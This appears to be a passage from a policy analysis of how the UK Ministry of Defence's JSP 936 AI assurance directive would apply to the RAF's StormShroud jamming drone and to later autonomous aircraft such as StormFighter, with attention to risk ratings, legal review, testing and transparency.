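The fullest official account of progress is the RAISO report of October 2025, which the UK Ministry of Defence based on the organisations' own assurance statements. The report described responsible AI in defence as being at a "formative stage". Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and several had built the directive into their existing checks. A minority were not yet using AI. Every statement identified the shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people as the biggest problem. Organisations also wanted more consistent contract terms. Turning policy into practical guidance for specific uses was still "an ongoing task".

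The MOD concluded that governance matched the level of AI activity, but published no figures that would let anyone test this. It did not report how many systems received each risk rating, how many teams tailored the rules or whether anyone halted a project. It also did not assess the RAF separately. The report is good evidence that the MOD has appointed people and started processes, but much weaker evidence that those processes have changed what the forces field.

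Hiring outside experts may not solve the skills problem quickly. techUK's *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security* (2026), which summarises research by the Alan Turing Institute's security centre and Imperial College London, describes factors that limit both supply of and demand for AI assurance services.

The Defence AI Centre has tried to fill the gap in guidance with an AI Practitioner's Handbook. According to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, a commentary for the law firm Burges Salmon, the handbook covers assurance from the start of a project to monitoring in service, with templates, checklists and routes for escalating problems. Teams record a model's purpose, performance and limitations on a "model card". A "system card" covers the wider equipment and its surroundings, because a model that performs well alone can still fail as part of an aircraft. Suppliers do not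 need their own RAISO. The section on law, ethics and governance, where the directive relies most on judgement, was still in development when Whittaker wrote.

The centre has also launched a pilot platform where suppliers can test their models on defence tasks (UK Ministry of Defence, *Launching the AI Model Arena*). The platform could help the MOD compare products early, but a good score on a standard task would not replace trials in the conditions where a particular aircraft will fly.

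In June 2026, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow published a more critical assessment, *AI Assurance in UK Defence*. They carried out a structured interpretive review of the requirements in Part 1 of JSP 936 and grouped the practical difficulties into eight areas, including judging whether evidence and argument are adequate, managing that evidence, human interaction with AI, and ethics. They concluded that JSP 936 provides a foundation for governance but that putting it into practice will take better methods, more guidance and more capable organisations. Because they analysed only the text, their review can show where a project is likely to struggle but not how often projects do. Still, their conclusion is close to what the defence organisations reported about themselves eight months earlier.

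## How would the rules apply to StormShroud and the aircraft that follow it?

StormShroud, the radar-jamming aircraft that the RCO helped to develop, reached the RAF in about a year, just as the MOD was introducing JSP 936. The MOD does not appear to have published any assessment of the aircraft under that directive. Outsiders can still infer much of how the rules would apply from the directive and from what officials, manufacturers and journalists have disclosed.

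### Mosquito, the swarms and the 2024 strategy

StormShroud followed a failed attempt to give fighters an uncrewed partner. In 2019, Dstl and the RAF began work on a low-cost design, which became Project Mosquito. On 24 June 2022, nine days after launching its AI strategy, the MOD announced that Mosquito would not go beyond the design phase, according to Shephard Media's *StormFighter*. After a detailed review, the MOD and its industrial partners had agreed to stop. The following month, Wing Commander Colin Welsh of the RCO indicated that the RAF still wanted aircraft of this kind.

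The RAF was also experimenting with swarms of small drones under the Alvina programme. Air Chief Marshal Sir Mike Wigston, then head of the RAF, said 216 Squadron had "proved beyond doubt" that swarming drones were useful. FlightGlobal reported that he described exercises with Dstl and industry in which more than 20 very cheap drones worked together against "threat systems". But The Aviationist's *UK Reveals StormShroud Electronic Warfare Drone* (2025) states that as of 2024 the squadron had not completed any drone testing or evaluation. Both accounts could be true if the squadron took part in demonstrations but never completed a formal evaluation. Without published results, the swarm trials are weak evidence of what the technology can do.

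Sir Richard Knighton, the RAF's new head, said that cancelling Mosquito had taught the service useful lessons, and by March 2024 the RAF had a broader plan that sorted its autonomous collaborative platforms (ACPs) into three tiers, according to Neumann (2024) in *UK disposable frontline drones set for 2025 deployment*. Tier 1 aircraft last for one or very few missions. Tier 2 aircraft should survive, but the RAF can accept losing some. Tier 3 aircraft are too valuable to lose.

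The RAF's *Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy* gives the RCO a part in providing the first usable aircraft. The RAF wants ACPs to carry out assigned tasks "without continuous human control" and to recognise targets automatically, and AI rules would apply to both objectives. Neither objective breaks MOD policy, which lets people control a system by setting its limits in advance, but together they come close to letting a machine choose what to attack.

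The RAF also wrote that it might have to "modify, adjust, or dispense with levels of regulatory process" to meet a threat quickly. It limited this to high-risk operations against an adversary and did not say which processes it meant. The strategy predates the public version of JSP 936, which has no exemption for such operations. The strategy raises legal and ethical questions only in its foreword, where the RAF promises to resolve the debate over them later, although the RAF's summary says the strategy highlights key issues of law and autonomy.

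### What the RAF bought

StormShroud combines two existing products. The airframe is the AR3, a small uncrewed aircraft from the British-Portuguese company Tekever, and the jammer is BriteStorm, which Leonardo began developing in Luton in 2017. BriteStorm is a "stand-in" jammer, meaning it flies closer to the enemy's radars than the fighters it protects.

StormShroud began as an urgent capability requirement, a formally endorsed need that allows a shortened timetable. Delivery came a year after endorsement, according to the RAF's *StormShroud arrival marks the future of UK Air Combat Power*. The RAF declared a minimum deployable capability on 1 April 2025 and announced the aircraft's entry into service on 2 May. FlightGlobal reported a first order of 24 aircraft, and Breaking Defense (2025) put the "initial" procurement at £19 million. That would be about £790,000 per aircraft if the money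 covered only those 24, but it may also have paid for ground equipment.

According to the RAF's *StormShroud Takes Flight*, 216 Squadron first flew StormShroud in service in June 2025 at RAF Spadeadam, a range in northern England, marking "the beginning of intensive development and testing". The squadron started with single aircraft and flew several at once over Salisbury Plain in December 2025. It flew in Cornwall in February 2026 and planned British and international exercises for the rest of the year. None of these accounts mentions combat use.

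The RAF therefore declared the aircraft deployable two months before its squadron first flew it in service. Others had presumably flown it earlier, since Dstl, which had technical leaders embedded in the RCO, helped to design trials and analyse the results. But much of the testing that would traditionally come before entry into service came after it.

### Is there any AI on board?

JSP 936 applies only if StormShroud contains AI, and public evidence does not show whether it does. BriteStorm detects and evaluates the signals around it, then chooses the most relevant countermeasure, according to Shephard Media's *StormShroud enters service with UK RAF to suppress enemy air defences*. It uses digital radio frequency memory, which records a radar pulse and sends back an altered copy to confuse the receiver. BriteStorm could choose countermeasures from a fixed table that matches each known radar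 to a response, which would be ordinary automation, or it could use a machine-learning model that classifies unfamiliar signals.

The distinction between automated and autonomous systems may matter less than it seems. The UK Ministry of Defence describes automated systems as performing only pre-programmed actions, but its examples of AI techniques include expert systems, which often consist of hand-written rules. Assessing a radar threat and choosing a response is also work that human specialists do. A cautious team would probably apply the directive to BriteStorm, but a team short of time could reasonably argue that it falls outside the directive's scope.

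The next version should be easier to classify. The RAF said in 2026 that work had begun on the advanced autonomy that would make such aircraft "truly game-changing", which suggests that the version in service has little of it. FlightGlobal expects the aircraft to become capable of autonomous swarming with the help of AI. The directive applies as soon as anyone identifies a possible use for AI, so the team working on that upgrade should already be following it.

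### Is jamming a use of force?

A jammer such as StormShroud emits radio energy and does not physically damage its target, so it probably does not count as AI "in kinetic effects", one of the two categories the MOD singles out for special attention. It is less clear whether StormShroud belongs in the other category, novel and contentious uses, because militaries have jammed radars since the Second World War, but the RAF promotes StormShroud as the first of a revolutionary family of aircraft.

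StormShroud probably needs a legal review under Article 36, which covers new "means" and "methods" of warfare as well as weapons. The RAF's 2024 strategy lists stand-in jamming among the ways to suppress enemy air defences so that other aircraft can get through to attack. Equipment with that purpose should count as a means of warfare. The review should be fairly simple, because jamming a military radar does not by itself injure anyone. Reviewers might look harder at the effect on nearby civilian air traffic radar or emergency communications.

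### Conditions and hazards

StormShroud's published specifications suggest some of the limits of its operational design domain. It cruises at 46 knots (about 85 kilometres an hour), climbs to 12,000 feet, takes off from a catapult and lands by parachute and airbag. A 40-knot headwind, which is not unusual at 12,000 feet, would leave it almost stationary over the ground. StormShroud cannot keep up with a Typhoon, so a crew would have to launch it well ahead of the fighters and rely on it being in the right place when they arrive.

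For the jammer, the domain would be a set of radars, frequencies and operating modes. This is probably the harder part to define, because armed forces often avoid using some radar modes in peacetime so that nobody can record them. If BriteStorm uses machine learning, its training data would lack those modes.

A hazard analysis would probably include at least these cases:

- the jammer misidentifies a radar and chooses a countermeasure that does not work, while a pilot flies on in the belief that it has;
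- it interferes with friendly or civilian equipment;
- the enemy uses its transmissions to locate it, or recovers a crashed aircraft and studies the jammer;
- the aircraft comes down on people, or its launch team, which the RAF trains to work in "high threat environments", comes under attack.

The rules would also complicate updates. Leonardo promotes BriteStorm as "rapidly reprogrammable" between missions, which is valuable when enemy radars change. But the MOD's definition of software includes "all relevant data", so loading a new library of radar signals could count as changing the software. If the jammer's AI depends on that library, the squadron would need a quick way to check old and new behaviour before the next flight, perhaps by playing recorded signals to the jammer on the ground.

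### Approval and handover

The worst plausible outcome of an AI error on StormShroud is that an enemy shoots down a crewed aircraft that was relying on the jammer. The impact would be grave, but the fighters have other defences and their commanders can plan for the jammer to fail. A team might therefore rate the residual ethical risk as moderate, which would keep approval inside the RAF, or as major, which would require approval from a defence-wide committee. For a major risk, the team should also record why it chose AI over existing technology and get agreement to that decision.

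At handover, the RAF's RAISO would have to understand and accept the risk of using any AI on board, and the squadron's duty holder would need to be satisfied that the aircraft was under adequate control. DE&S later described StormShroud as "formally delivered to the RAF". If DE&S handed it over, its own RAISO should have checked that the RAF had proper lines of accountability. If the RCO handed it over, the RAF would have been checking itself, because the RCO is part of the RAF. A RAISO must also be satisfied that any AI developed outside the UK meets British policy, which could apply here because Tekever has Portuguese roots.

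The timing gave the project some leeway. The RAF must have endorsed the requirement in about spring 2024. The MOD had issued a version of JSP 936 to staff by 24 May that year but did not publish it until November, when the project was more than half finished. The directive has no specific rule for projects already under way. Under it, owners of older AI that is still running or "being repurposed" should comply as far as possible and assess the extra risk where they cannot. This provision might cover any AI that BriteStorm inherited from its years of earlier development, but it would not cover new autonomy added in 2026.

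The RAF may also have had less practice with the directive than other parts of the MOD. In May 2024, when the MOD's ethics panel discussed putting the directive into effect, the ministry chose the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency to brief members because they were "among the frontrunners". That does not show that the RAF was behind, and no public document records whether or how the StormShroud team used the directive.

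### If the aircraft chose its own targets

A contrasting hypothetical case is a swarm of twenty disposable aircraft, each with a small warhead. An officer sets an area and a time limit, and the aircraft search for mobile radars, divide the targets among themselves and dive on them without further human approval. All the entries in this table are inferences, including those about StormShroud.

| Issue | StormShroud | Hypothetical armed swarm member |
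|---|---|---|
| Does it contain AI? | Possibly now, and probably after the planned upgrade | Yes |
| Does it merit special attention? | Possibly, as a novel use | Yes, as AI in kinetic effects |
| Article 36 review | Probably needed | Certainly needed, with target recognition central to it |
| Human involvement | People decide when and where to jam | People set the area, time, target types and number of attacks, and ideally can call it off |
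| Worst likely error | A fighter loses its protection | The swarm kills civilians or friendly troops |
| Likely approval | The RAF or a defence-wide committee | The Second Permanent Secretary, or ministers by exception |

The number of aircraft in the swarm also affects the risk of a wrongful attack. If each aircraft has a 1% chance of attacking the wrong thing, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack by twenty aircraft is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. The errors probably would not be independent, since all twenty aircraft would run the same software. Several might misidentify the same vehicle, and an aircraft that shares its mistake could send others to the same place. The MOD requires teams to consider such "emergent effects and cascaded failures" between connected systems.

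The approval level in the last row is likely but not guaranteed. A team that trusted its limits on area and time could argue that the residual risk was only major. The argument for sending the decision higher is that those limits would not protect a school bus inside the marked area.

### Fielding first and testing later

The RAF calls StormShroud one of its first "high-risk capabilities", brought into service with "a balanced and risk-aware approach to assurance" that avoids excessive delay and cost. The 2024 strategy uses "high-risk" to describe operations for which the RAF designs equipment to a level of risk that suits the threat. The term is not a rating on the MOD's ethical risk scale, so it does not show that StormShroud needed a minister's approval. However, project leaders must tell their RAISO about AI of "medium or high risk", and they would find it hard to justify leaving the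 RAISO out of a project that uses AI and that the RAF itself calls high-risk.

Knighton had been arguing for this approach since 2023. In a speech reported in King's College London's *RAF needs to adapt as world becomes more unstable* (2023), he said he wanted equipment ready on the shelf even if nobody had proven it "to a factor of 10 to the minus 8 or 6". He presumably meant the probability of a serious failure, which aviation engineers often measure per flying hour. The RAF would need about three million flying hours without such a failure to show, by flight testing alone and with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in a million hours. Its 24 StormShrouds would have to fly around the clock for 14 years. Engineers support such claims mainly with analysis and component tests, but these also take time and money. Asking for less proof is reasonable when the aircraft weighs 25 kilograms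 and carries nobody.

Early fielding also produces evidence that laboratory tests cannot. Tekever says the AR3 has flown more than 10,000 combat hours for Ukraine, so the RAF started with an airframe that had already been used in war. Once 216 Squadron had the aircraft, it could work out tactics and find faults while the manufacturers were still improving the design. Some of the squadron's reservists are specialists from the drone industry.

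Drone Wars UK's *Autonomous Collaborative Platforms* (2024) reports that Knighton went further when the RAF launched its 2024 strategy, saying it would have to "do less testing" and accept equipment that performs less well to change fast enough for a future war. The campaign group warned that autonomous drones were developing faster than international discussion of how to control them. A more practical objection is that the Ukrainian hours show how well the AR3 flies, but not whether BriteStorm will defeat a particular radar. This would also be hard to find out in war, because a jet that fails to return may leave no record of whether the jammer was at fault.

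The case for fielding StormShroud early looks stronger, provided that "in service" mostly means trials and exercises, as it appears to have done so far. The aircraft is cheap and unarmed, and a commander can limit how much a pilot depends on it. That would change if the RAF sent pilots into defended airspace relying on the jammer before testing it against realistic radars. The case is much weaker for the armed swarm, because the people harmed by its early mistakes would include civilians.

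### What the public can check

Very little has been published about the assurance of RCO systems. For StormShroud, the RAF has published its phrase about risk-aware assurance, a list of trial locations and basic specifications, and Dstl has described its own role. No ethical risk rating, statement of operating limits, test result or confirmation of a legal review appears to be public for StormShroud or any other RCO system. The MOD's 2025 report on its RAISOs covers whole organisations and does not give these details for individual systems.

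In *Britain's military AI revolution*, Iain Overton of the British charity Action on Armed Violence argued that secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards in British military AI raise concerns about human control (Overton, 2026). The complaint about secrecy fits StormShroud well. The complaint about contractors fits only partly, because companies make both the aircraft and the jammer but Dstl's scientists helped to run and analyse the trials. Outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguards were weak, because the MOD has not disclosed which ones the project used.

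In November, *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) added that the MOD fails to record civilian harm. That matters little for a jammer, but a team cannot monitor how often an armed aircraft's software makes fatal mistakes unless someone records the deaths.

The MOD says its policy rests on "meaningful human control", exercised through context-appropriate human involvement. It also accepts in JSP 936 that defence must be "seen to be ethical", with as much transparency as security allows. Security justifies some secrecy about StormShroud, because a list of the radars it can jam would be very useful to Russia. But the MOD could confirm that a legal review took place, or state who approved any AI and at what level of risk, without revealing anything about the jammer.

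### Tranche 2 and StormFighter

The RAF's next purchases could move it closer to using armed uncrewed aircraft. In July 2025, DE&S asked companies about a second group of aircraft in a notice titled *Autonomous Collaborative Platform Tranche 2* (2025). It sought information on jammers, aircraft that are hard to detect, cheap one-way aircraft with electronic or "kinetic" payloads, and software for "fully autonomous Command and Control" of uncrewed aircraft. DE&S estimated that a contract would be worth £20 million, excluding tax, and run from April 2027 to April 2029. The notice was market research, not an order, and did not mention AI or JSP 936.

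The UK has promised not to develop fully autonomous weapons. An aircraft under fully autonomous control is not necessarily such a weapon, because the software might fly and navigate while a person chooses every target. However, if one company supplied the one-way aircraft and another the autonomy software, the combination could be far riskier than either product, and whoever integrates them would need to assess the combined system.

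The government's 2026 Defence Investment Plan included £5 billion for drones and more than £5 billion for military AI, according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026). In July 2026, the RAF's new head, Sir Harv Smyth, announced two designs that build on StormShroud: Storm Chrome, for electronic attack, and Storm Fire, a one-way attack drone that can reach targets up to 1,000 miles away (Breaking Defense, 2026). Storm Fire would clearly be a weapon, but it need not select its own targets, since a person could choose the coordinates it flies to.

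StormFighter, which a minister launched on 16 July, is more ambitious. It is a collaborative combat aircraft, an uncrewed jet that fights alongside crewed ones. BAE Systems has built a demonstrator, Brontanax, and a senior official told Janes that the RAF was working to fly one of these aircraft in 2027. According to Shephard Media, the investment plan had allowed until 2030 for a demonstrator, but Aviation Week's *RAF Boss Speeds CCA Plan, Details Combat Fleet Ambition* reports that Smyth wants a usable aircraft before the end of the decade. The £300 million set aside will not buy a fleet, since Shephard Media estimates that the RAF might need 490 aircraft at a cost of about $3.2 billion.

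UK Defence Journal reported that Defence Secretary Wes Streeting said the aircraft would "carry missiles and confuse the enemy", flying five at a time and 500 miles ahead of the Typhoon pilots. Human control would be difficult at that distance. If the fighter flew at 40,000 feet and the uncrewed aircraft at 10,000, the curve of the Earth would block a direct radio link beyond about 420 miles. The pilot would need a relay, which an enemy could jam. The pilot would also have to divide attention between five aircraft. The team would have to decide what each aircraft may do when it loses contact, especially whether it may still fire.

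More testing capacity may help. The UK government's *UK drone transformation to strengthen armed forces* describes a large new drone testing centre in Swindon and an Uncrewed Systems Taskforce to field autonomous equipment quickly. Gaps in paperwork would be harder to excuse for StormFighter than for StormShroud, because the MOD published JSP 936 some twenty months before StormFighter's launch, so the team can apply the directive from the start.
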